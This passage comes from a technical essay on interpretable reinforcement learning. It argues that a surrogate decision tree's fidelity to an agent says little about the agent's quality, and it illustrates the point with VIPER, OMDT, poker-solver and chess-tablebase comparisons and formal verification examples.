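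The notation makes this easy to miss, because these papers write the copied policy as $\pi^*$, the standard symbol for an optimal policy. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) also use the symbol in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, but they state that it stands for an arbitrary policy, which they do not assume to be optimal. In *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) complained that guarantees of this type implicitly assume a good policy to copy. Their example is a website that already uses a set of rules to lay out its landing page. A guarantee that a new system will be almost as good as those rules is useless to the owner, who can keep using the rules.

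Foster and colleagues also prove a bound that is easier to interpret:

$$J(\pi) - J(T) \le R\,\rho$$

$R$ is the range of the total reward in an episode, and $\rho$ is the probability that the two policies choose different actions at least once in an episode. $\rho$ can be large even when the score per step is high. If the score were 97.9 per cent and mismatches were independent across steps, only about 12 per cent of 100-step episodes would contain no mismatch.

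Foster and colleagues also show that learning from recorded data alone can avoid the $H^2$ growth if the learner trains on a logarithmic loss (a penalty for giving the copied action a low probability) and uses one set of parameters for every step. In that setting, querying the copied policy interactively brings no general improvement. Researchers had thought that learning from recorded data alone must suffer from this growth, which was the main theoretical argument for methods like DAgger. The paper's main results assume that the learner can represent the copied policy exactly, which a tree small enough to read usually can't.

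Newer theorems specifically for readable surrogates have the same form. *RGMDT* (Chen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) bounds the "return gap" between a tree with a limited number of leaves and the network, not between the tree and an optimal policy. The bound shrinks as the tree gets more leaves and grows when states that share a leaf differ in how much each action is worth. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) proves a bound for "any expert policy" and any surrogate, again relative to the expert. This bound is also very loose. With a discount of 0.99, it multiplies the squared difference between the policies by about half a million, although no return in that setting can exceed 100.

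### How VIPER brings in the reward

DAgger treats every disagreement alike. VIPER doesn't, and since it uses estimates of return, one might expect it to escape the argument so far. Write $Q^\pi(s,a)$ for the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the agent, and $V^\pi(s)$ for the expected return from following the agent throughout. VIPER keeps DAgger's rounds of collecting and labelling states, but changes how it fits the tree in each round:

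1. VIPER gives each recorded state a weight, $w(s) = V^\pi(s) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$. This is the return that the worst available action would lose if the network took over again afterwards.
2. It draws a new training set from the pooled records, choosing states in proportion to their weights.
3. CART fits the next tree to that training set instead of to the whole pool.

In a corridor where every action leads to the same return, the weight is 0, so the tree can choose any action without penalty. At the top of a staircase, where a wrong move would lose the entire return of 6, the weight is 6. A small tree therefore uses its few questions where mistakes would lose the most return.

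The weights measure lost reward relative to the agent's own behavior, however, and this causes a problem at the fork. The true values there are 6 for right and 10 for left. The robot goes right, which is the worse action, so the weight is 6 − 6 = 0, and VIPER would leave the fork out of the training set. In practice, the values come from the agent's own training. The robot never went left, so its estimate for left is still 0. The weight is then 6 − 0 = 6, and VIPER would emphasize copying the robot's choice to go right, which earns 4 less than going left on every trip.

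Some training methods adjust action probabilities directly and don't estimate returns. For networks trained this way, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action in place of return estimates. The weight then measures the network's confidence, so the tree's training emphasizes the states where that confidence is highest, whether or not the network is right.

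The theory behind the weights starts from an exact identity, their Lemma 2.1. Bastani and colleagues write $J$ for cost, but in terms of return the lemma is

$$J(\pi) - J(T) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_t^{T}}\Big[V_t^\pi(s) - Q_t^\pi\big(s, T(s)\big)\Big]$$

where $d_t^T$ is the distribution of states at step $t$ when the tree is in control. Each term is the return lost by letting the tree choose one action before the agent takes over. When the terms are added, everything cancels except the agent's return from the start and the tree's. No step in the proof requires the agent to be optimal. For the tree that wrongly turns left at the fork, the only term is 6 − 10 = −4, a gain. With an optimal agent no term could be negative, because no single action could beat the agent's own.

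From this they derive Theorem 2.2. With high probability, and after enough rounds, one of the learned policies satisfies

$$J(T) \ge J(\pi) - H\varepsilon_N - \tilde O(1)$$

The factor $u$ no longer appears because $\varepsilon_N$ now averages *weighted* disagreements. The $\tilde O(1)$ hides logarithmic factors. A surrogate that is accurate in the critical states gets a better bound, whereas DAgger's bound assumes the worst-case loss for every mistake.

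The theorem covers Q-DAgger, a relative of VIPER that needs a smooth, bowl-shaped loss. Decision trees don't have one, and Bastani and colleagues describe VIPER as a heuristic. Even where the theorem applies in full, what it guarantees depends on which policy the symbol stands for. The surrogate earns about 10 at the fork if that policy is optimal, but about 6 if it is the robot's. In their introduction, Bastani and colleagues describe the network as providing "the optimal action", but the theorem doesn't require this to be true or help show that it is.

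### Ninety per cent agreement and a return of zero

Bastani and colleagues built a small task to show how badly plain agreement can mislead. The task's size depends on $k$. With $k = 9$, it is a corridor of 19 cells, numbered −9 to 9, and an episode lasts at most 30 steps. The walker starts at cell 0. A way down from cell −8 leads to a reward of 30. Cell 9, at the right-hand end, gives 30 − α, where α is a constant between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, that reward is 29.5. The left-hand end gives nothing. The policy to copy is optimal. It walks left to cell −8, goes down and collects 30.

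Suppose the only surrogates available are "always left" and "always right".

| Surrogate | Moves that match the copied policy | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| Always right | 1 of 10 | 29.5 |

"Always left" disagrees with the copied policy once, at cell −8, where it walks past the way down and loses the entire return. "Always right" disagrees nine times. Eight of those disagreements lose nothing, because the copied policy could still turn round and reach the 30 in time. The ninth, the step into cell 9, loses 0.5. (The published proof gives the disagreement rates as 1/30 and 29/30, while the table counts only the ten moves that each surrogate makes, but the order is the same.) Choosing by fidelity therefore selects "always left", which has a return of 0. The loss in Lemma 2.1, averaged over the 30 steps, is 1 for "always left" and about 0.017 for "always right", so choosing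 by that loss selects "always right", the better surrogate.

The agent here is perfect, and the failure is entirely in the copying. Changing one number moves the failure to the agent. If the reward below cell −8 is 0 and the agent's policy stays the same, that policy earns 0, while "always right" becomes the best policy in the corridor at 29.5. The agreement rates are still 9 in 10 and 1 in 10. VIPER's weights no longer help because they are all 0, since no action can do worse than a policy that earns nothing. Theorem 2.2 still holds, but the return it guarantees is about 0.

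A surrogate can score well on fidelity because it acts badly. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a learner driving along a cliff. If the learner drives straight over the edge, no later action can help, and the expert simply chooses "straight" from then on. The learner also chooses "straight", so if it falls at the first of 100 steps, its fidelity in the states it visits is 99 per cent. In a less extreme case, from an experiment in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a surrogate for a Ms Pac-Man agent agreed with the agent 82.9 per cent of the time but played poorly.

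Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to train on the expert's expected future cost after each action instead of on agreement with the expert. They acknowledge that this assumes a good expert, and they describe a case where a good expert is not enough. The learner can take a short road between two cliffs or a long, safe road. It could manage the long road, but the expert can drive the short one, so the expert's costs make the short road look attractive. The learner isn't skilled enough to drive it and eventually falls off.

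### When a verdict carries over

None of this makes fidelity irrelevant to quality. If someone already knows that the agent is within $g$ of the best possible return, Foster and colleagues' bound gives

$$J^* - J(T) \le g + R\,\rho$$

Suppose that a better-trained robot is within 0.1 of optimal, total reward ranges from 0 to 10, and the tree departs from the robot in at most one episode in a hundred. The tree is then within 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 of optimal. Foster and colleagues show that $\rho$ is the same in both directions, so if we knew instead that the tree was within 0.1 of optimal, we could conclude that the robot was within 0.2. The same reasoning can show that a policy is bad. A tree that departs equally rarely from the always-right robot can't earn more than 6.1. In each case, fidelity lets us extend a judgment about one policy to the other, but we have to make the first judgment by other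 means.

Sometimes an agent's score is enough to show that it acts well. The pole-balancing agent reached the maximum reward, and the Pong network that Bastani and colleagues copied won by an average of 21.0 points out of a possible 21. The Pong score would be equally good evidence if they had never fitted a tree to the network.

Most tasks have no such ceiling in their rules, but we can sometimes compute one. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) points out that any policy someone can run gives a lower limit on the best return, while upper limits are harder to find. One way to get an upper limit is to imagine a planner that can see the future. Suppose the left route yields 20 or 0 with equal chance, which is still 10 on average, and the right route always yields 6. The planner goes left when left will yield 20 and right when it won't, so it averages 13. No real policy can average more than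 that, so the robot that always goes right falls at most 7 short of the best policy.

The true gap is 4, so the limit is loose. The method tightens it by adjusting the planner's reward to offset what it foresees. When the planner goes left, the method subtracts 10 if left gives 20 and adds 10 if left gives 0. Going left is then always worth 10 to the planner, and the upper limit falls to 10. In general, the ideal adjustments depend on the unknown optimal values, so people use estimates and get a limit between the loose one and the exact one. *Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2020) uses such limits to judge a given policy. A small difference between the policy's result and the limit shows that the policy is close to optimal. A large difference is ambiguous, because the policy may be poor or the limit may be loose.

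A *policy certificate* does a similar job during training. It is a number $U$, computed from the data so far, such that the policy's optimality gap is at most $U$ with a stated high probability. *Policy Certificates* (2018) introduced the idea, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends deploying a policy only once $U$ is small enough. If the designers at the fork know only that no route gives a reward above 20, and the robot has never gone left, the data can't rule out a reward of 20 there. The certificate for the policy "always right" therefore can't be lower than 20 − 6 = 14. After enough trips to the left, it would fall towards 4. Fitting a tree to the robot's usual trips would never lower it, because those trips contain no information about the left route. The efficient methods in these papers are for tasks small enough to list every state in a table, and the 2018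 paper left continuous states to future work.

### Could simplicity stand in for a standard?

High fidelity from a small tree might seem to suggest that the agent acts well. A small tree can copy an agent closely only if the agent's behaviour is simple, at least in the tested states. Good solutions are often simple, and a jumble of special cases often means that something went wrong in training.

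At the fork, "go left" and "go right" are equally simple because each needs exactly one leaf. Armstrong and Mindermann found more generally that a preference for simple explanations can't identify the goal behind a known policy. An agent that perfectly pursues a goal behaves identically to one that has the opposite goal and perfectly works against it, and the second agent is barely more complex to describe. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the agent's goal or rationality that can't be learned from its behaviour.

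The argument from simplicity can have some force if past agents show that small trees fit good agents more often than bad ones. Suppose half of the agents from some training process are good, and a small tree closely fits 80 per cent of the good ones but only 40 per cent of the bad ones. A close fit then raises the chance that an agent is good from 1/2 to 2/3. If small trees fit both kinds equally often, a close fit doesn't change that chance. If they fit bad agents more often, which is possible because a worse policy can need a smaller tree, a close fit lowers it. To learn which case applies, someone must first judge many agents by their returns.

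### Proving an agent bad and proving it good

Every approach above that worked used something besides agreement: a ceiling on the return, data about untried actions, or a record of how similar agents turned out. An outside standard can also be very informal. A warehouse manager who knows that the left route yields 10 can spot the robot's mistake just by reading "at the fork, go right". Without fidelity, the manager might be criticising a choice the robot never makes, but recognising the mistake still depends on knowing the routes.

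A reference policy is another such standard. If it earns 9 at the fork, the robot's gap is at least 3, which is enough to show that the robot is suboptimal. Matching the reference would not show that the robot is optimal, because there could be a better route that neither takes.

The method that Chang and colleagues propose has a similar limit. It tries alternatives to the learner's own choices, one decision at a time, and compares the results. That would find the left route at once, and it lets a learner outperform the policy it started from. But the method guarantees, roughly, that no *single* change of decision would help much, so it can still miss a route that improves the result only after two changes.

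To show that an agent is good, you need an upper limit on the return any policy could achieve. The return of an optimal reference policy is such a limit and is also achievable, but someone has to be able to compute it.

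## Tests on problems whose best policy can be computed

When a task is small and fully specified, researchers can compute an optimal policy and train a surrogate to copy it. Because the original policy has an optimality gap of zero, any return the surrogate fails to earn is due to errors in copying. Researchers can also check a trained agent, such as a chess engine, against perfect play.

### How value iteration works

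The equation for $V^*$, the best achievable return from each state, has $V^*$ on both sides, so *value iteration* starts with a guess for each state, usually 0. It then computes the right-hand side from the current guesses, uses the results as the new guesses, and repeats.

Suppose the delivery robot starts at an entrance, where it can only move forward into a lobby. In the lobby it can hand over its parcel for a reward of 8, which ends the episode, or continue to the fork, where left gives 10 and right gives 6. With a discount of 0.9, the values develop as follows:

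| Sweep | Entrance | Lobby | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

In the first sweep, handing over the parcel in the lobby looks best, because the fork still has a value of 0. In the second, continuing is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than 8. A fourth sweep doesn't change the values, so they satisfy the equation. The optimal policy takes the best action in each state: forward, forward, left.

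In tasks where the agent can return to earlier states, the values may never settle exactly. But each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most the discount $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$, a thousand sweeps shrink it by a factor of more than 20,000. The final values also show how much return each wrong action would lose.

### Copying an optimal policy and maximising return

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, solved 13 small tasks with value iteration, then compared two ways of producing a decision tree of depth 3, which has at most seven questions and eight leaves. VIPER copied the optimal policy and used that policy's exact values to weight the states. Their own method, OMDT, searches for the tree with the highest return without copying a policy.

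OMDT treats the search as one large optimisation problem. Its main unknowns are the numbers $x_{s,a}$, which give how often the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. It solves

$$\max \sum_{s,a} x_{s,a}\, R(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x_{s,a} = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a} p(s \mid s',a)\, x_{s',a}$$

where $p_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. The constraint makes departures from each state equal arrivals. Further constraints require every state to take the action named at the leaf it falls into, and the tree's questions are unknowns too. The solver keeps the best tree found so far, along with an upper limit on what any tree of that depth could earn. When the two meet, it has proved that no tree of that depth is better.

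Each run had a two-hour limit, and the table gives averages over three runs. Returns are scaled so that acting at random scores 0 and an optimal policy scores 1. A small tree can score below 0 because always taking the same few actions can be worse than acting at random.

| Task | States | VIPER (copies an optimal policy) | OMDT (maximises return) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D navigation | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
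| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Inventory management | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic lights | 361 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 4 by 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Frozen lake, 8 by 8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Frozen lake, 12 by 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Computer network 1 | 256 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Computer network 2 | 256 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Computer network, tree-shaped | 128 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
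| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

OMDT earned more than VIPER on eight tasks and tied on three. VIPER was ahead by 0.01 on one of the computer networks and by a wide margin on tic-tac-toe. By definition, no depth-3 tree can beat the best one, so OMDT hadn't found the best tree for either task in two hours. On tic-tac-toe, it scored 0.61 at depth 2 and 0.43 at depth 3. A depth-3 tree can do anything a depth-2 tree can, so 0.43 must be below the best possible score. Vos and Verwer's solver proved its tree optimal on 7 of the 13 tasks. On the others, copying sometimes produced a decent tree faster.

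### Why copying an optimal policy can fail

On the frozen lake, the agent has to cross a grid to a goal without falling into holes. The ice is slippery, so each move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side or the other. Vos and Verwer plotted 10,000 crossings of the 12 by 12 lake for each policy. The optimal policy often goes through the right-hand part of the grid. VIPER's tree uses some of its eight leaves to copy what the optimal policy does there, but an agent following the tree never gets that far. Too few leaves remain for the left-hand part, where the agent keeps falling into holes. OMDT's tree uses its leaves for the squares the agent visits when following it.

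VIPER also trains on squares that its own trees reach, but it keeps the squares that the optimal policy visited in the first round, which is probably why the right-hand squares still influence the result. VIPER's score on this lake fell from 0.30 with trees of depth 2 to 0.19 at depths 3 and 4, while OMDT's rose from 0.34 to 0.68 and then 0.81.

VIPER's poor result on the XOR task must have a different explanation, because the next state there is random whatever the agent does, so there are no unreachable states to waste leaves on. Each state is a point in a square, and one action is right in two diagonally opposite quarters while the other is right in the remaining two. Four leaves are enough, and OMDT scored 1.00 even at depth 2. The fault lies with CART, the algorithm VIPER uses to fit its trees, because it picks one question at a time and no single first question separates the two actions.

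Vos and Verwer report returns but not agreement rates, so we don't know how faithful VIPER's tree was on the lake. We can calculate agreement for XOR, where a matching action earns 1 and a mismatch loses 1. A tree that matches the optimal policy in a share $p$ of states scores $2p - 1$, so a score of 0.34 means about 67 per cent agreement. The other tasks have no such formula, because how much a mismatch lowers the return depends on where it happens.

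### Exact copies and small trees

A tree with no size limit can copy a policy perfectly. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that builds such trees from policies computed in advance. *dtControl 2.0* (2021), which describes a later version, explains that the tree represents the policy exactly instead of generalising from examples. In Vos and Verwer's tests, these trees earned the optimal return on all 13 tasks. They matched the policy in every state, and value iteration had already shown that policy to be optimal.

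The drawback is size. For 3D navigation, the exact copy had 68 questions, while OMDT's tree earned the same return with 7. Many of the extra questions concern choices that hardly affect the result. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl2+ε*, illustrate this with a robot on a hillside that has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and that slides south on one move in ten. They cut the tree in two stages:

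1. The exact copy of an optimal policy has 33 nodes, counting both questions and leaves.
2. Leaving out states that the policy never reaches, along with similar simplifications, brings it down to 21 nodes. The tree is still optimal.
3. Allowing the probability of success to fall by up to 0.001 brings it down to 5 nodes: go up to the top edge, then right to the border, then down.

The five-node tree is a good controller and easy to remember, but it doesn't describe the optimal policy accurately. It moves the robot up in some places where the optimal policy moves it right, so the robot may slide into an obstacle repeatedly. When Kinská and colleagues allowed a loss of 0.01 on a standard set of benchmarks, almost half of the benchmarks needed only a single-node tree, which chooses the same action in every state.

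*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) uses a maze as a simple example of the trade-off between a tree's size and its performance. A robot has to reach the exit in as few steps as possible, and each move has a 10 per cent chance of going astray. The only optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average, and a tree needs a depth of at least 4 to represent it. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps, about 4 per cent more. This smaller tree makes poor choices in a staircase-shaped corner, but it steers the robot away from there.

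No depth-2 tree can agree with the optimal policy in every cell of this maze. The 13.3-step tree makes its errors in cells the agent rarely enters. Another depth-2 tree could match the optimal policy in more cells and still take longer, if its few errors were on the main route. So even when the copied policy is optimal, choosing the most faithful tree of a fixed size can mean choosing a worse controller. Fidelity of 100 per cent requires a depth-4 tree, which can have up to 15 questions instead of 3 and takes half a step less.

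A tree can also have low fidelity and still earn the optimal return. Andriushchenko and colleagues found tasks with an optimal tree of depth 2, even though the optimal policy their solver had computed didn't fit into a tree of depth 5. These tasks have several optimal policies, and the solver happened to find a complicated one. The depth-2 tree must disagree with that policy in some states, but it earns the same return.

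To find such trees, their method, dtPaynt, searches over sets of trees. For each set, it computes the best policy the set could contain if the tree structure is ignored, and discards the set if that policy is no better than the best tree found so far. If the policy is better and fits in a tree, that tree becomes the new best. If it is better but doesn't fit, dtPaynt splits the set and tries again. On one communication protocol it found a tree with 10 questions that achieved 93 per cent of the optimal performance, while dtControl's tree, which copied the optimal policy exactly, was 38 times larger. It also outperformed OMDT on most of the larger tasks in the comparison. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, speed up OMDT's kind of search by alternately evaluating the current tree and looking for a better one. They warn that imitating a complex optimal policy can be counterproductive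 when the best readable policy behaves differently.

Someone who still wants to fit a tree to a solved policy can at least penalise the more harmful errors more heavily. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026), which studies when a busy language-model service should lower the quality of its answers, weights each wrong action by how often its state occurs under the optimal policy and how much value the action loses. The tree could still do badly if its actions lead to states that the optimal policy rarely visits, so the study also lets the tree choose the actions in simulation.

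### Distance from a poker solver and money lost

In poker, the players can't see each other's cards, so a good strategy has to be unpredictable. The usual standard is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. An equilibrium strategy often chooses randomly among actions. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026) discusses one hand with which the equilibrium strategy calls 63 per cent of the time, raises 37 per cent and never folds.

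Wang and colleagues trained trees and neural networks to copy more than 250 million decisions from a commercial solver, whose strategies are very close to equilibrium. They measured each copy's fidelity by the average difference between its probabilities and the solver's. They also measured the expected money lost if the copy makes one decision and the solver's values apply to the rest of the hand.

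These scores can differ a great deal because, at equilibrium, all the actions in a mix are worth the same. Consider two copies of the strategy above:

| Copy | Call | Raise | Fold | Average difference | Money lost at this decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.25 | None |
| Folds one time in ten | 53% | 37% | 10% | 0.07 | A tenth of what folding gives up |

The second copy is much closer to the solver's mix, but it is the only one that loses money here.

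In Wang and colleagues' results, the final readable tree differed from the solver by 0.087 on average and lost 0.44 per cent of the pot per decision. A two-layer network was closer to the solver, at 0.068, but lost more, at 0.55 per cent. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the tree's inputs included summaries of value from the solver, while the network had only the raw description of the game. But two models with the same inputs differed from the solver by nearly equal amounts, 0.053 and 0.057, and lost 0.37 and 0.21 per cent respectively. Across all the models, those closer to the solver mostly lost less.

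The money lost at one decision also doesn't show how much an opponent could gain by exploiting a player's habits. A player who always calls with this hand loses nothing against an opponent who sticks to the equilibrium, but can lose to one who notices the habit. To measure this, Wang and colleagues solved two complete endgames, covering all play after the last card, and calculated how much each tree would lose to the best possible opponent. Each lost between 2 and 3.5 times as much as it did against the fixed equilibrium opponent. In both endgames, the tree closer to the solver lost less against both opponents.

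Wang and colleagues used the probability difference to choose between versions of their tree because they wanted to explain the solver's strategy. Someone choosing a tree to play poker would need to know how well each version does against the best possible opponent.

### Chess engines against perfect play

The policies copied so far were optimal or very nearly so. Chess endgames let us instead compare a trained agent of unknown quality with perfect play. Programs have worked backwards from checkmate to build *tablebases*, which store the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) explains that tablebases play perfectly within their piece limit, while chess engines choose strong moves that, in most positions, are not guaranteed to be perfect.

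Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, checked Leela Chess Zero against tablebases in nine types of endgame with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result under perfect play, for instance from a win to a draw. Positions often have several moves that keep the result, and all of them counted as correct, even those that won slowly.

Leela has a neural network that suggests moves and a search that looks ahead before choosing. Haque and colleagues' counts add up to 47,586 mistakes by the 2021 network alone in 20.7 million positions, or about one in 435. With a search of 400 simulations per move, the same network made 714, or about one in 29,000. An early version of the network, with almost no training, made mistakes in about a tenth of the positions.

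The averages hide weak spots. In endings with a queen against a rook, the stronger network missed only 0.15 per cent of wins but turned 2 per cent of draws into losses. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared Leela's network with Stockfish's at matched playing strength. Without search, Leela's network erred in 4.6 per cent of those same draws and Stockfish's in 9.6 per cent. More search usually helps, but not always. In one position that Haque and colleagues analysed, the network's first choice was a winning move. A search of up to 1,600 simulations replaced it with a move that only drew, and the search settled on the winning move only after about 2,700.

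Neither study fitted a surrogate to an engine, but a perfect copy of Leela's network would repeat all 47,586 mistakes.

Comparisons with exact solutions have revealed mistakes by strong programs in other games too. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested the strongest open-source Go program on endgame puzzles that an exact solver can handle. In one set, KataGo started from won positions and kept the win in 90.8 per cent of its matches against the solver. Husna and Müller also report that when researchers solved the board game Awari, they found that two leading programs, previously thought almost perfect, chose a correct move in only 82 and 87 per cent of cases.

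A perfect reference can also show how much a good result depends on the opponent. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) tested a hand-built network on checkmating with a king and rook against a lone king. The network checkmated one particular defender from 61.8 per cent of positions, but could force mate against every possible defence from only 8.7 per cent.

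### From small tasks to large ones

All these tests need a task whose best policy can be computed, which rules out most of the tasks people train agents for. OMDT requires a complete specification of the task, and the largest task in its 2023 tests had 2,424 states. dtPaynt has handled tasks with more than a million states, but only where a small decision tree does well.

Success on the solvable part of a task is also a poor guide to the rest. A chess game starts with 32 pieces, but tablebases cover positions with at most seven. Leela with search was almost perfect with four pieces, yet Husna and Müller report that some five-piece endings were far too hard for even the strongest network with deep search. The tablebase tests cover every legal position of a given type, including many that rarely come up in play, so their error rates aren't the error rates for real games.

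The computed policy is optimal only for the task as written. In Vos and Verwer's blackjack, the deck never runs out, an ace always counts as 11, and players can't double their bets or split pairs. A tree that scores 1.00 there could get less than the best possible return under the usual casino rules.

We also can't estimate from the 13 tasks how often small trees are good enough elsewhere. Trees of depth 3 came close to optimal on 8 of them, but these are small textbook problems, and the rate could be different for drones or power grids. The tasks can still provide a counterexample to a general claim. On the 12 by 12 lake, a small tree trained to imitate an optimal policy achieved less than a fifth of that policy's improvement over acting at random.

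## Proofs about the surrogate and what they show about the agent

One way to judge an agent is to compare it with an exact solution to its task. Another is to check it against a *specification*, a written statement of what a policy must always or never do, such as "the paddle never misses the ball." A policy either meets a specification or breaks it, even if nobody knows the optimal policy, so people can use specifications on tasks far too large to solve exactly.

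An agent can meet a specification without earning a high return. A switched-off robot meets "never block the fire exit", and the delivery robot that always goes right can meet it while losing 4 on every trip.

Trials can show that a policy breaks a specification, but they cover only the starting states tested, whereas a proof covers every starting state in a given set. Trees are much easier to prove things about than networks, which is why Bastani and colleagues built VIPER.

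### Turning a tree and a game into constraints

One of the proofs uses a toy version of Pong. A ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and a paddle at the bottom moves left, moves right or stays put. Five numbers describe the state: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. The game ends if the ball reaches the bottom and misses the paddle.

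"Never" covers infinitely many steps, which a solver can't check one by one. But suppose that whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it gets back there within 40 steps. The same claim then applies again from its new position, and so on forever. The ball's vertical speed is at least 1, so 40 steps are enough for a trip down the screen and back. The proof therefore needs to cover only 40 steps:

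1. Each leaf of the tree becomes an if-then statement. One leaf might give "if the ball is right of 12 and the paddle is not, the action is right".
2. The rules of the game become if-then statements too. Between bounces, for instance, the ball's next position is its current position plus its velocity.
3. Both sets of statements are repeated for each of the 40 steps, with new variables for each state.
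4. A final statement claims that the ball starts in the upper half and never gets back there.

With $Y_0$ for the upper half, $T$ for the tree, $f$ for the rules of the game and $\wedge$ for "and", the result is

$$s_0 \in Y_0 \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{t=0}^{39}\big[a_t = T(s_t) \wedge s_{t+1} = f(s_t,a_t)\big] \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{t=1}^{40} s_t \notin Y_0$$

This formula describes a game that the tree loses. A solver called Z3 searches for numbers that make the formula true. If it finds some, they describe a complete losing game, called a *counterexample*. If it proves that there are none, the tree never loses from any of the infinitely many starting states.

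The same formula can include a network, but each neuron adds a variable and an either-or condition at every step. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini report in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) that tools for checking a network's single decisions are mature. Such a tool can check, for example, that a robot never chooses "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, even if its sensor readings are slightly off. Checks over many steps need known dynamics and are still limited by scale, and checking teams of agents is an open problem.

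### What VIPER's proofs covered in 2018

In Atari Pong, VIPER's tree had 769 nodes and matched the network's perfect score of 21. Bastani and colleagues had no equations for how the Atari game moves from state to state, so they couldn't prove that the tree always wins. They proved *robustness* instead, which is how far the state can change before the tree's action changes. This took under 3 seconds for each of five states. Reluplex, a leading tool for networks at the time, needed between 12 and 649 seconds for four of those states on a separately trained network, and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. Robustness is a weak standard, though. A tree that always moves the paddle up is perfectly robust, and it loses. (Researchers later found a flaw in Pong agents that appears only when someone alters the game.)

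In toy Pong, the network and a 31-node tree both earned the maximum reward of 250 in trials. Z3 still found a game that the tree loses. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The network didn't lose from that start, so the two must have chosen different actions at least once.

Bastani and colleagues found that either of two repairs was enough. One added a question at the top of the tree that sends the problem states to a safer action. The other lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9, which changes the game, not the tree. With either repair, Z3 proved in under 5 seconds that the tree never loses. Reward in this game depends only on how long play lasts, so the proof also shows that the tree is optimal from the starting states it covers, but not that the network is.

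The cart-pole proof covers much less. The network had to move a cart to the right while keeping a pole upright. It earned the maximum of 200 in trials, and so did a tree with a single question. The specification required that the pole never fall below a certain height, but Z3 checked only the first 10 steps, using a linear approximation of the cart's motion that is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright.

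Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove *stability* for a cart that was not supposed to travel. Stability means that the cart and pole settle towards rest in the upright position. The network and the tree both earned a reward of 200, but neither was stable, because the reward depended only on keeping the pole up. The researchers then trained another tree on a controller from classical control theory. This tree also earned 200, and they proved it stable near the upright position using a more accurate approximation of the motion. Because the two trees earned the same reward, distinguishing them required checking the stability specification.

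### Failures after the tenth step

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, extended the cart-pole check to 200 steps and also required the cart to stay on its track. They used VIPER to extract 21 new trees from a network and tracked sets of states instead of single games. The method starts with a box containing every permitted starting state. The tree's tests split the box into pieces, each with a single action. The program then uses the equations of motion to move each piece forward one step and checks whether any piece has left the safe region. The computed boxes are slightly larger than the sets of states the system can reach, so a "safe" result is a proof, but an "unsafe" result can be a false alarm.

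None of the 21 trees passed. To rule out false alarms, König and colleagues ran the trees from 100 million random starting states, and 20 of the trees did fail within 200 steps. The three trees that had averaged at least 490 out of 500 in trials all passed the check for the first 10 steps. One of them failed from only 12 of the 100 million starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a start.

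The agent earns one point in this task for each step before a failure, so a failure both lowers the return and violates the specification. But an average over trials can hide a rare failure.

König and colleagues also automated the kind of repair that Bastani and colleagues made by hand. They trace each failure back to earlier states and train the tree further from there. On a second task, in which a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree that provably gets the car to the top from every permitted start. These trees learned directly from reward and control the car themselves, so nobody has to extend the proof to a network.

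### When a proof about the tree covers the agent

If the agent chooses the same action as the tree in every state the tree can reach from the permitted starts, the two behave identically, and a proof about the tree also holds for the agent. Agreement in most of those states isn't enough, because the agent may fail in the few where they differ.

For example, suppose the delivery robot and its tree choose the same action in 999 of 1,000 recorded states, so the tree's fidelity is 99.9 per cent. In the remaining state, a person is standing in the corridor. The tree selects "wait", but the robot backs into the fire exit. A solver could prove that a robot following the tree would never block the exit, even though the actual robot blocks it whenever someone is in its way.

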